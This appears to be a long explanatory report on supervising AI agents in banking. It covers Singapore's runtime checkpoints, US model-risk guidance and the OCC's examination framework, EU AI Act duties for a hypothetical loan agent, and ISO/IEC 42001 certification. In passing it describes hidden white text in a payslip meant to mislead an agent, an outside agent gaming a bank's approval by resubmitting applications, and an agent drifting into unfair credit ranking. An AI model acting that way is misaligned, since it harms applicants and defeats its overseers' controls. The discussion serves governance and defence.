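MAS has supported more detailed work alongside the guidelines. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a group of 24 banks, insurers and other firms completed a risk management toolkit that covers agents. In July, MAS and industry partners published a white paper on "Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime". According to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026), the paper's main idea is checkpoints that verify and record an agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out.

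For the loan agent, such a checkpoint would check each payout against the limits per loan, per applicant and per day before it reached the payment system, and block any payout that would exceed one of them. It would do this in a fraction of a second, and more consistently over two thousand applications a day than any human reviewer could. It would not catch a 4,000-euro loan based on a misread salary, because that payout is within every limit. Firms have tried the safeguards in payments, wealth management and compliance reviews, but Xinhua reports no results.

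MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents. A bank that designs its controls now may therefore have to revise them before the second deadline in October 2028.

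## How US bank supervisors examine agents

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework in November 2026 that tells its own examiners what they may look at, whereas MAS in Singapore tells banks what it expects of their AI. Less than seven months earlier, US regulators had replaced the guidance that banks had followed for 15 years, and the replacement left out agents.

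Examiners inspect a bank's records and question its managers. If they find a problem, they can issue a formal notice called a matter requiring attention, and the OCC can follow it with an enforcement action. Examiners' findings are confidential, so outsiders rarely learn what an examiner asked a particular bank about its agents.

### Model risk management under the 2011 guidance

Banks used statistical models to make lending decisions long before they had agents. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on controlling these models. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the Fed's reference number. RiskTemplate (2026), a website for risk managers, describes it as the baseline for every model inventory and validation framework at OCC-supervised banks.

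Suppose the bank in the loan example used a scorecard before it had an agent. A scorecard is a formula that turns an applicant's income, debts and repayment history into a probability of default. Under SR 11-7, the bank would list the scorecard in an inventory, along with its purpose, owner, data sources, known limits and the date of its last validation.

Validators would then ask whether the design makes sense, for example whether data on salaried employees can support predictions about the self-employed. They would also compare the predictions with what happened, which is called back-testing. If the scorecard gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, about 300 should default. If the defaults were independent, the number would usually fall between 267 and 333, so 450 would suggest that the scorecard was too optimistic. A recession could also produce 450, because it affects many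 borrowers at once, and the validators would have to work out which explanation was right.

Between validations, the bank monitors whether the mix of applicants has changed and how often staff override the score. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", a critical review by people who understand the model, have no stake in its approval and have enough influence to get it changed. This rules out a validator whose bonus depends on the number of loans, or a junior analyst whom the lending department can ignore.

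### Why agents fit it badly

SR 11-7 treats a model as something that turns data into a quantitative estimate. The loan agent produces estimates, but it also opens records, sends letters and pays out money. IBM's *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) argues that the main risk with agents is a mistaken action, not only a wrong or misleading output. A back-test of the scorecard wouldn't reveal that the agent had misread a monthly salary as a yearly one, because the scorecard would calculate correctly from the wrong income.

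A scorecard also gives validators the same number each time they run it on the same application, whereas an agent may decide differently the second time. If an agent approves a borderline application in 90% of runs, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five test runs will all end in approval, in which case the validators will probably conclude that it is stable.

Suppliers can replace models faster than banks can validate them. If a validation takes three months and the supplier replaces the underlying model every two months, the bank never has a validation of the version it is using. Validators also have little evidence for judging whether the design is sound, because suppliers rarely disclose a language model's training data and no accepted theory predicts how the model will read a payslip.

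Another white paper from IBM argues that agents don't need a new kind of governance, only a more explicit, continuous and disciplined use of model risk management, combined with the three lines model and the bank's existing work on operational risk. This seems right for the inventory, the named owner and the independent challenge, which need little change for agents. It is less convincing for validation, because back-testing a number doesn't test what an agent does, and the bank needs to check, for example, whether the agent asks for approval when it should.

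### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Fed calls SR 26-2 and the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance will be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, which covered much of what the loan agent does.

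The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed-rule software not based on such theories. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

If the loan agent calls a conventional scorecard to estimate the chance of default, the guidance covers the scorecard but not the language model that reads the payslip and decides what to do next. It also excludes the program that enforces the 5,000-euro limit, because that program only compares two numbers. A bank could follow the guidance exactly and validate the scorecard thoroughly, but never test the language model, which is the part most likely to misread an income.

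Despite the exclusion, a bank that uses agents must still operate safely and soundly and obey the law. For instance, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the lender's reasons. Those reasons are hard to provide if the bank relies on a reasoning trace, which may omit what drove the decision.

The agencies also said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects evidence and opinions but does not require banks to change anything.

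*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objects that SR 26-2 doesn't settle who governs agents. Its answer is that records management, procurement, legal, internal audit, risk and compliance must all update their assumptions. That is sensible, but if six departments share the work, a bank can easily end up with nobody in charge of the agent. The article therefore proposes testing whether the bank can name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes without making a phone call first.

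### What the OCC means by "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework for examining banks' use of AI. The OCC uses "super intelligence", or SI, for everything that a federal statute already calls artificial intelligence, along with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term comes from an executive order published in October. SI therefore includes both the loan agent and an ordinary chatbot, whereas "superintelligence" elsewhere usually means AI that far exceeds human ability.

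The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, since the April guidance covers other models. The agencies said in April that they left these systems out because they were novel and changing rapidly. In November the OCC gave the same reason for writing a "living document" and updating it regularly. The OCC also discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of SI, and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

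The framework's central principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. When a bank classifies a use of AI, it may consider those consequences, how much people oversee the system, and how much of the decision and action passes from people to the system (the "transfer of agency"). The technology's sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

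The bank could run three versions of its loan agent on the same language model. The first summarises the application for a clerk, the second recommends a decision that the clerk must approve, and the third makes the decision and pays out the loan. The risk rises with each version, although the technology is equally advanced. KPMG's four types of agent would not capture this difference because they reflect how complex an agent is.

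In the second version, if the clerks approve the recommendations without checking them, a bank that classified the agent by its written procedure would understate the risk.

### The six pillars and sixteen components

The OCC sorts sixteen components into six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two of them.

| Pillar | Purpose | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Define what the agent may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
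| Risk | Assess the consequences if an output or action is unfit | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | Prevent unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Approval or monitoring by people; cybersecurity; legal compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management |
| Oversight | Establish who monitors the agent and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; approval or monitoring by people again; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
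| Resilience | Detect, contain and repair failures while critical work continues | Operational resilience; cybersecurity again |
| Assurance | Provide evidence that controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

Much of this overlaps with the KPMG, McKinsey and IMDA lists, but some details add to them. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that a bank may document what an agent is *not* designed to do, and "who or what" may start it. For example, the bank might record that the loan agent is not designed for business loans and that only the application system may start a case. Otherwise another team could connect its own agent and use the loan agent for something nobody had tested.

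When a human is on the loop, the OCC looks for active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene. The loan agent makes a decision every 43 seconds if applications arrive evenly around the clock. In the six minutes an employee spends on one file, the agent decides about eight more, so the employee has the authority to intervene but little practical ability to do so. The bank could fix this by holding every approval and payout until the next morning, which would give staff time to cancel suspicious ones but make honest applicants wait a day for their money.

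The data component covers data that the system creates, including prompts, logs and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). If the loan agent copies a payslip into its log and memory, deleting the original doesn't remove the applicant's salary from the bank's systems. The data component can conflict with the documentation component, because an investigator would want every document the agent read, while privacy rules may require the bank to keep as little as it can. One compromise is to keep the full text for as long as an applicant can dispute a decision, and after that only the fields the agent used.

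Monitoring should cover average performance as well as rare events that could cause serious harm. Suppose the loan agent pays the wrong account once in 100,000 applications. Its payment accuracy would be 99.999%, yet it would make a wrong payment about every 50 days. Such rare errors barely change the average, so the bank needs an alert for each payout to an account that isn't in the applicant's name.

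Morrison Foerster also mentions outside agents that reach the bank through its normal channels. An applicant might tell a personal agent to get a loan, and the agent might submit slightly different versions of the application until one is approved. No employee or supplier of the bank controls the agent, so the bank can't restrict the agent's permissions. The bank can only limit what it accepts, for example to one application per person per month.

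The OCC keeps model risk management but adapts it. How often, how thoroughly and how independently a bank validates an agent may depend on the possible consequences, how fast the system changes, how much its results vary between runs, and how much it relies on a supplier's model. Much the same features make agents a poor fit for SR 11-7.

### Classifying the loan agent

The framework includes a method for sorting agents into risk tiers, but the OCC calls it illustrative, so a bank can use its own scale. Morrison Foerster lists nine factors that a bank could consider when classifying an agent. The table applies them to the loan agent.

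| Factor | The loan agent | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of the decision | Grants or refuses credit | High |
| Reversibility | Staff can reopen a refusal if they learn that it was wrong, but can't easily recover a payout | High |
| Customer and financial impact | Up to 5,000 euros per loan, with 2,000 applicants a day | High because of the volume |
| Autonomy | No human approval up to 5,000 euros | High |
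| Data sensitivity | Salaries, bank statements and credit records | High |
| Explainability | A reasoning trace that may omit the real reason | High |
| Provenance (the origin of the model and data) | A supplier's model reads documents that applicants provide | Medium to high |
| Permission scope | One credit record at a time, but also the payment system | Medium |
| Interdependencies | Relies on a credit bureau and a payment system | Medium |

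The agent would rate near the top of any sensible scale, but some of its ratings depend on the bank's choices. Holding payouts overnight would make mistakes easier to reverse, and removing the payment tool would narrow the agent's permissions. The data would remain highly sensitive in any design, because the agent can't assess a loan without the applicant's financial information.

How the bank combines the factors matters as much as the ratings. For example, a simple program that moves the bank's own money between accounts by fixed rules might score 3 out of 3 for consequence, reversibility, financial impact and permissions, and 1 for the other five factors. Its average would be 1.9, below the midpoint of the scale, although it could lose a very large sum overnight. The OCC warns about this kind of agent in its example. The bank should therefore let the worst possible consequence set a minimum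 tier, and use the other factors only to raise it.

### What force the framework has

According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC calls its framework a resource for examiners that sets no supervisory expectations, enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements. The OCC doesn't expect banks to use the framework to assess their own AI.

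It isn't much stricter with examiners, who "may" use it to identify considerations specific to AI. The OCC tells them to tailor an examination to the bank's size, complexity and risk profile, and to how material its use of AI is. They should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and the bank doesn't have to define a separate risk appetite for it. The loan agent's bad loans therefore belong under credit risk, and its wrongful refusals under compliance risk. This keeps the agent within processes that already have staff and budgets. The disadvantage is that one faulty language model could cause a modest problem in each of four categories, and nobody would add them up. Managers may still set a risk appetite for AI if they want to see the total.

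Existing OCC policy also limits how examiners can use guidance. Under the federal regulations, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, examiners will not issue a matter requiring attention for "non-compliance" with supervisory guidance, although they may refer to it for examples of safe and sound conduct. An examiner therefore couldn't criticise the bank merely for lacking an item in the framework. The examiner would have to show that the loan agent creates a real risk or breaks a law, and could then point to better practice elsewhere.

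Even so, Morrison Foerster considers the framework a useful indication of what examiners may look at. Banks reasonably prepare for the questions they expect, and SR 11-7 shaped their practice for 15 years although it was also only guidance. A bank with a loan agent could prepare for questions like these, which follow from the components:

- What may the agent not do, and which people or systems can start it?
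- Who is accountable for it by name, and who can suspend it?
- What has changed since the last risk assessment, including changes that the supplier made?
- How would the bank notice a serious error that happens once in 100,000 cases?
- When did staff last practise stopping the agent, and what happened to the applications that were waiting?
- Which customers did a failure affect, and what did the bank do for them?
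- How many important processes depend on the same supplier?

The OCC's framework is for examiners of national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. State supervisors oversee state-chartered banks together with the Fed or the FDIC, and issued their own examination playbook in September 2026.

### The dispute over weaker supervision

The OCC narrowed what its examiners can criticise while it was giving them more to consider. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that on 27 August the two agencies directed examiners to focus on material financial risks, and that they limited supervisory lookbacks, which require a bank to re-examine its past transactions. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the agencies want examiners to pay less attention to process and documentation.

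The agencies have a reasonable case for not writing detailed rules on agents. Guidance can become a requirement that nobody intended, and in 2025 the OCC had to clarify that its guidance on models didn't require community banks to validate their models every year. An examiner who spends a week on missing signatures has less time to examine an agent that can empty an account. Detailed rules would also soon be out of date. If existing law already covers bad loans, discrimination and data leaks, examiners can use their judgement and leave the choice of technology to the bank.

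Critics reply that regulators are loosening supervision as the risks grow. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap the policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism, because they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks. The OCC's May risk report supports her concern about the threat. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), it warned that AI makes fraud easier and increases the speed, scale and sophistication of cyberattacks on banks. The report also recognised that banks can use AI to defend themselves, so it doesn't settle whether examiners need more power.

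The main disagreement is whether poor process is a minor fault or, as critics argue, an early sign of serious trouble. For agents, the critics seem to have the better argument. Most of the recommended controls are processes and documents, such as an inventory, a log, a record of tests and a rehearsed shutdown. A bank without them may have no problems for a year. But it can't create the log after a failure, and without the log it may not be able to find the customers it harmed.

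Some of the harm an agent can do to people also falls outside a test of material financial risk. Without controls, the loan agent's bad loans would cost 20,000 euros a day, or 7.3 million a year. That is roughly 0.02% of a 30-billion-euro bank's assets, and an examiner might reasonably decide that it isn't material. Wrongful refusals would barely appear in the accounts, because the bank would lose only the interest. If the agent wrongly refused ten people a day, 3,650 a year would go without loans they should have had. Examiners could still act if the refusals broke lending law, but they would first have to find them, and a lookback is one of the few ways to do so.

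The agencies' approach works better for agents that can cause a sudden large loss, such as one with access to the bank's main payment accounts. An examiner can judge that risk to be material before any loss occurs. The new standards may even help in these cases by shifting attention from the many harmless chatbots to an agent that could endanger the bank.

To provide evidence on the dispute, the OCC could publish each year how many agent failures its examiners found, how much those failures cost the banks and their customers, and which controls were missing beforehand. It could do this without identifying any bank. If poor documentation regularly preceded the expensive failures, the case for letting examiners criticise it early would be much stronger.

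## The EU AI Act applied to an agent

The EU's AI Act is a statute, so authorities can fine a bank for breaking it, whereas US examiners can use the OCC's framework only as a source of questions. US supervisors now concentrate on material financial risks, while the Act deals with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A wrongly refused applicant therefore matters more under the Act than a bad loan. Most of the duties that concern the loan agent start on 2 December 2027.

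### Why the loan agent is high-risk

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) doesn't define agents. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The loan agent easily fits this definition, since it reads a payslip, decides on a loan and moves money. The program that enforces the 5,000-euro limit probably wouldn't count by itself, because it applies a rule that a person wrote and infers nothing.

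The European Commission agrees that the existing definitions are enough. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that agents are not a separate category, and that the rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models apply to them. A general-purpose model, such as the language model inside the loan agent, can do many kinds of task. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary.

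Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(b) covers systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or set their credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. It would therefore not cover a separate program that only looks for forged payslips, or an agent that lends only to companies.

The European Commission's *Article 6* page describes an exception for systems on the list that pose no significant risk, such as those that do a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk, and the loan agent profiles every applicant by evaluating their finances.

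The loan agent would still be high-risk if a clerk approved each decision or if it were split into three agents. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, the Commission treats human oversight as a duty that comes with high-risk status and assesses agentic systems as a whole. The OCC lets a bank treat an agent that only recommends a decision as less risky than one that also pays out the loan, but under the Act both are high-risk.

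### Who is the provider?

The provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system. Providers have far more duties, so the bank needs to know early whether it is a provider. In every row of this table, the bank is the deployer.

| What the bank does | Provider | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a finished loan agent and uses it as supplied | The supplier | Article 3(3) |
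| Builds the agent on a rented language model | The bank | Article 3(3) |
| Puts its own name on a bought loan agent | The bank, although a contract can divide the duties differently | Article 25(1)(a) |
| Substantially modifies a bought loan agent | The bank | Article 25(1)(b) |
| Uses a general office agent, not classified as high-risk, to decide on loans | The bank | Article 25(1)(c) |

A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the intended purpose. If the supplier assessed its agent as a tool that recommends decisions and the bank connects it to the payment system, the bank probably becomes the provider. Raising the loan limit from 5,000 to 7,500 euros might not make the bank the provider if the supplier had tested the agent on loans of that size.

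A bank that becomes the provider this way needs information that only the original supplier has. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, the supplier must hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) separately requires a written agreement on information and access between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model or component for it. This requirement has no such exception, so the bank may still have a claim, but the Commission hasn't yet published its guidelines on Article 25.

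### What the provider must do before launch

**Risk management (Article 9).** Throughout the system's life, the provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the residual risk is acceptable. The bank can start from its risk register, but that lists only the bank's own potential losses, so it has to add harms to applicants, such as a loan refused because of a misread salary. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it set beforehand. Neither the Act nor KPMG gives values for these, but under the Act an authority can demand to see the documentation.

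**Data governance (Article 10).** Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also examine the data for bias. The bank can do this for its 1,000 past applications, but it can't inspect the data a supplier used to train a language model, and it's unclear how far the bank is responsible for that data.

A new Article 4a lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as applicants' religion or ethnicity, to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work. A bank should therefore start with invented pairs of applications that differ in one detail, like those in the loan-officer experiment described earlier, and use real applicants' data only if that fails.

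**Technical documentation (Article 11).** The provider must describe the system's design, data, testing and oversight before launch, keep the description up to date and retain it for ten years. Deloitte's Specification would already contain much of this.

**Logging (Article 12).** The system must automatically record events over its lifetime, in enough detail to trace risky situations and later changes. A log of documents, queries and payments would meet much of this requirement. The Act doesn't mention reasoning traces.

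**Human oversight (Article 14).** The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its outputs and stop it. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every loan, but the bank can't comply by appointing someone who has no time to intervene.

**Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).** The provider must reach an "appropriate" level of each and state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, which gives a buyer a figure to hold the provider to. The article lists inputs designed to make a model err as a threat. White text hidden in a payslip to mislead an agent is a clear example.

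**Quality management (Article 17).** The provider needs written procedures for design, testing, changes and record-keeping. A bank can meet most of this requirement by following the internal governance rules that already apply to it under financial law, but the Act's own requirements still apply to risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reports.

**Conformity assessment (Article 43).** The provider checks whether the system meets the requirements, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. For credit scoring, the provider does the check itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can need an outside body to assess them. It also creates a code for outside bodies that assess "Agentic AI", but the loan agent won't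 need an outside assessment.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the supplier replaces the language model every two months, the provider could face six assessments a year. The provider can avoid this by planning for updates in the original assessment, for example by specifying the tests that each new model must pass. Such a plan covers only models that behave much as expected.

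### Duties once the agent is in use

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The bank must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people with the authority and support they need, and make sure the data it controls are relevant and representative. It must tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in the decision. If it has reason to think the agent endangers people's health, safety or rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend the agent and inform the supplier and the authority without undue delay.

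Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and banks keep them with their other records under financial law. Six months is too short for the loan agent, because a borrower may not miss a payment until after a year. If the bank kept the logs for only six months, it would already have deleted the evidence of what the agent had read.

Before first use, the bank must also assess the effect on fundamental rights (Article 27). Most private companies are exempt, but not those that assess creditworthiness. The bank describes who the agent will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and how people can complain, then sends the results to the authority. Since the Omnibus, the bank can reuse parts of its data protection impact assessment. This saves paperwork, but that assessment may cover little of the harm to an applicant who goes without a car because the agent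 refused her loan.

After launch, the provider must collect data on the system's performance and act on the findings (Article 72). The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin.

Providers must report serious incidents to the authority (Article 73). These include deaths, serious harm to property and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A single misread salary probably wouldn't qualify, but a pattern of refusing women who would have been approved if they were men probably would. The deployer must inform the provider immediately, and the provider must normally report within 15 days of when either first learns of the incident. The loan agent would decide on 30,000 more applications in that time, so the bank should switch it off well before the report is due.

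### What only the law can impose

A bank that had KPMG's ten controls in place would already have much of what Articles 9, 12, 14 and 15 require. Forvis Mazars and IMDA also recommend controlling changes, and most of the frameworks recommend monitoring after launch. A consulting firm's recommendations can't give a refused applicant a claim against the bank.

The Act lets her complain to the authority (Article 85) and ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the agent's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86). The bank would do better to state the income and debts that the agent recorded than to copy out the reasoning trace, because she can spot a wrong figure at once. The Act doesn't entitle her to a new decision, although the GDPR lets people contest some fully automated decisions and have a person look at them.

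Reporting to authorities and public registration also depend on law. Mandatory reports could eventually give better figures than the surveys of agent incidents, but only for incidents that someone notices and that meet the Act's definition.

Article 99 sets the maximum fine for breaching most provider and deployer duties at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of 2 billion euros, that is 60 million, compared with the 7.3 million a year that the loan agent's bad loans would cost without controls. The maximum for prohibited practices is 35 million euros or 7%. These practices include exploiting people's economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm, so the bank could face the higher fine if its agent learned to push loans on desperate customers. Article 99 sets no maximum for skipping the fundamental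 rights assessment, so each member state decides that penalty.

The national financial supervisor normally oversees a bank's own lending systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, but the Omnibus exempts systems that financial institutions provide from AI Office supervision. If a model developer sold the bank a finished loan agent, the AI Office would supervise the developer and the national authority would supervise the bank.

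### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them in July because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most prohibitions; AI literacy, which since the Omnibus means supporting staff's knowledge without guaranteeing a level |
| 2 August 2026 | General application, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
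| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

*EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks were relieved by the delay to the high-risk rules. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) confirms that enforcement of the other rules began on 2 August. If the loan agent chats with applicants, they must already be able to tell that it isn't a person. The articles on incidents and explanations are outside the postponed chapter, but they probably won't affect the loan agent before December 2027, because they cover only high-risk systems and the rule that makes a credit-scoring system high-risk doesn't apply until then.

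If the bank puts the loan agent into service before the new date of 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once the agent's design changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption in Article 111 would let the bank run an unchanged agent for years without a conformity assessment, and applicants would have no right to an explanation under the Act.

Few agents will stay unchanged for that long, because suppliers withdraw old models. Replacing the language model looks like a significant change of design, since it alters how the agent reads every document. But the amended Act doesn't settle this, and a bank that wanted to keep the exemption would argue that the agent's tools, limits and purpose hadn't changed. A bank that launches in 2027 would be wise to meet the duties anyway, because they could all start to apply at the first model update.

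### Does "intended purpose" work for agents?

The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, contracts and advertising. This is simple for the loan agent but harder for a general office agent that a bank gives to 500 employees to summarise documents and write emails. One employee, a loan clerk, uploads an applicant's bank statements, asks the agent whether the applicant would repay 5,000 euros, and follows its advice.

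*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the Act can cope with agents. In its account, high-risk status depends on where people use an agent, not on how it works, so a supplier must ask what its customers will use the agent for and which other uses are foreseeable. If a customer changes the purpose, Article 25 makes that customer the provider. The clerk's question could therefore make the bank a provider, even though no manager decided on it.

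The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) strengthen this case. They classify a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. A provider that sells "an agent for every task in your bank" would have to meet the full set of duties for high-risk systems. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the added clarity as welcome but considers it unsettled whether authorities may go beyond an agent's stated purpose and consider how people actually use it.

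*Mind The Gap* (2026) calls the Act's reliance on a static intended purpose its "foundational flaw", because an agent finds its own ways to reach a goal while it runs, including ways that nobody programmed. It also argues that the division between provider and deployer no longer holds when a company takes an open-weight model, adds the software that lets it act and connects it to a live database.

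The objection about roles is the weaker one, because a company that does this has built a system and put it into service, which makes it the provider. Getting the information it needs is harder. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that real supply chains are often far more complex than the Act's fixed roles. Article 25(4) exempts free open-source components, other than general-purpose models, from the written agreement, and it's hard to see how a developer could sign an agreement with everyone who downloads its model.

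The objection about purpose is much stronger. Suppose the bank tells a customer-service agent to reduce missed repayments, and the agent starts to rank customers by how likely they are to repay and offers the lowest-ranked ones worse terms. It is now evaluating creditworthiness, which neither the supplier nor the bank intended. The provider's main duties come before launch, when nobody can assess a use they haven't thought of. The Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to consider foreseeable misuse and monitor their systems, but monitoring would find the problem only after the agent had treated some customers unfairly.

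The draft guidelines also give suppliers a reason to rule out credit decisions in everything they publish about a product. A clear exclusion keeps the product out of the high-risk category and can free the supplier from the duty to help a customer who repurposes it. A bank that uses the agent for lending anyway becomes the provider of a system it didn't build, and knows less about it than the supplier does. Making the bank the provider protects loan applicants only if the bank notices that its staff have started using the agent for lending.

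Until the Commission or a court resolves this, the bank can best protect itself by limiting the agent's permissions. A general agent that can't open credit records or reach the lending system can't easily take on lending work through the steps it chooses. The clerk could still upload the statements, so the bank would also have to search the agent's logs for questions about whether someone will repay.

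## ISO/IEC 42001 certification and the NIST frameworks

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a credit-scoring agent assesses its own compliance. A company that wants an outside opinion can seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor examines how the company manages AI, but doesn't certify that any particular agent is safe. NIST publishes free guidance but doesn't issue a certificate, and most of its work on agents in 2026 is unfinished.

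### What a management system standard requires

A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes that an organisation uses to run some part of its work. Companies have long held certificates for their management of quality (ISO 9001), the environment (ISO 14001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body, the IEC, extended this approach to AI with ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2023). The new standard has the same clause structure as the older ones, so a bank that already meets ISO/IEC 27001 can reuse many of its processes for internal audits and document control.

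Clauses 1 to 3 contain the scope, references and definitions. The requirements start at clause 4.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | For the loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Define its role, the interested parties and the boundaries of the system | Decide whether consumer lending is inside the boundaries |
| 5. Leadership | Set an AI policy and assign responsibilities | State that agents may decide small loans, and who answers for them |
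| 6. Planning | Assess and treat risks, assess impacts on people, set objectives, plan changes | Set a target for wrongful refusals |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents | Train the clerks who take over when the agent stops |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | Reassess the agent when the supplier replaces its model |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor, audit internally and report to top management | Compare refusals with the target |
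| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes | Fix the misreading of salaries, then look for other cases |

The impact assessment in clause 6 is separate from the risk assessment and covers effects on individuals, groups and societies. Wrongful refusals belong in the impact assessment even if they cost the bank little.

These clauses, like KPMG's controls, set no acceptable error rate, so two banks with very different limits could both conform. ISO also notes that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

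Annex A lists the controls. Mohandas, in an article for the association Women in CyberSecurity, counts 38 of them under nine objectives. They cover policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI lifecycle, data, information for interested parties, use of AI, and suppliers and customers. Most are broad. For example, the control on event logs requires logging at least while the system is in use, but doesn't require that the agent be unable to edit the log.

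A company doesn't need all 38 controls in Annex A. Its statement of applicability lists every control it considers necessary and justifies what it included or left out. The bank might exclude the control on acquiring data because its supplier trains the model. An auditor should question that, because the bank still has to acquire the 1,000 past applications it uses to test the agent. A company can also add its own controls, which is useful for agents because Annex A has none written specifically for software that calls tools.

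### How a company gets certified

The bank first has to run its management system long enough to complete an internal audit and a management review. In stage 1 of the certification audit, outside auditors review the bank's documents and check whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they interview staff and sample records to see whether the bank follows its own procedures. The bank corrects any failures, and someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

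Preparation can take far longer than the audit. According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the number of audit days depends on the size, complexity and maturity of the management system, and doesn't include the substantial time a company spends preparing. A company with no earlier ISO certificate may need even longer. The consultancy ISO QSL (2026) advertises that it can guide clients through the process in as little as eight weeks. That is enough time to write policies and hold one management review, but far too little to find out which of the loan agent's borrowers will stop paying.

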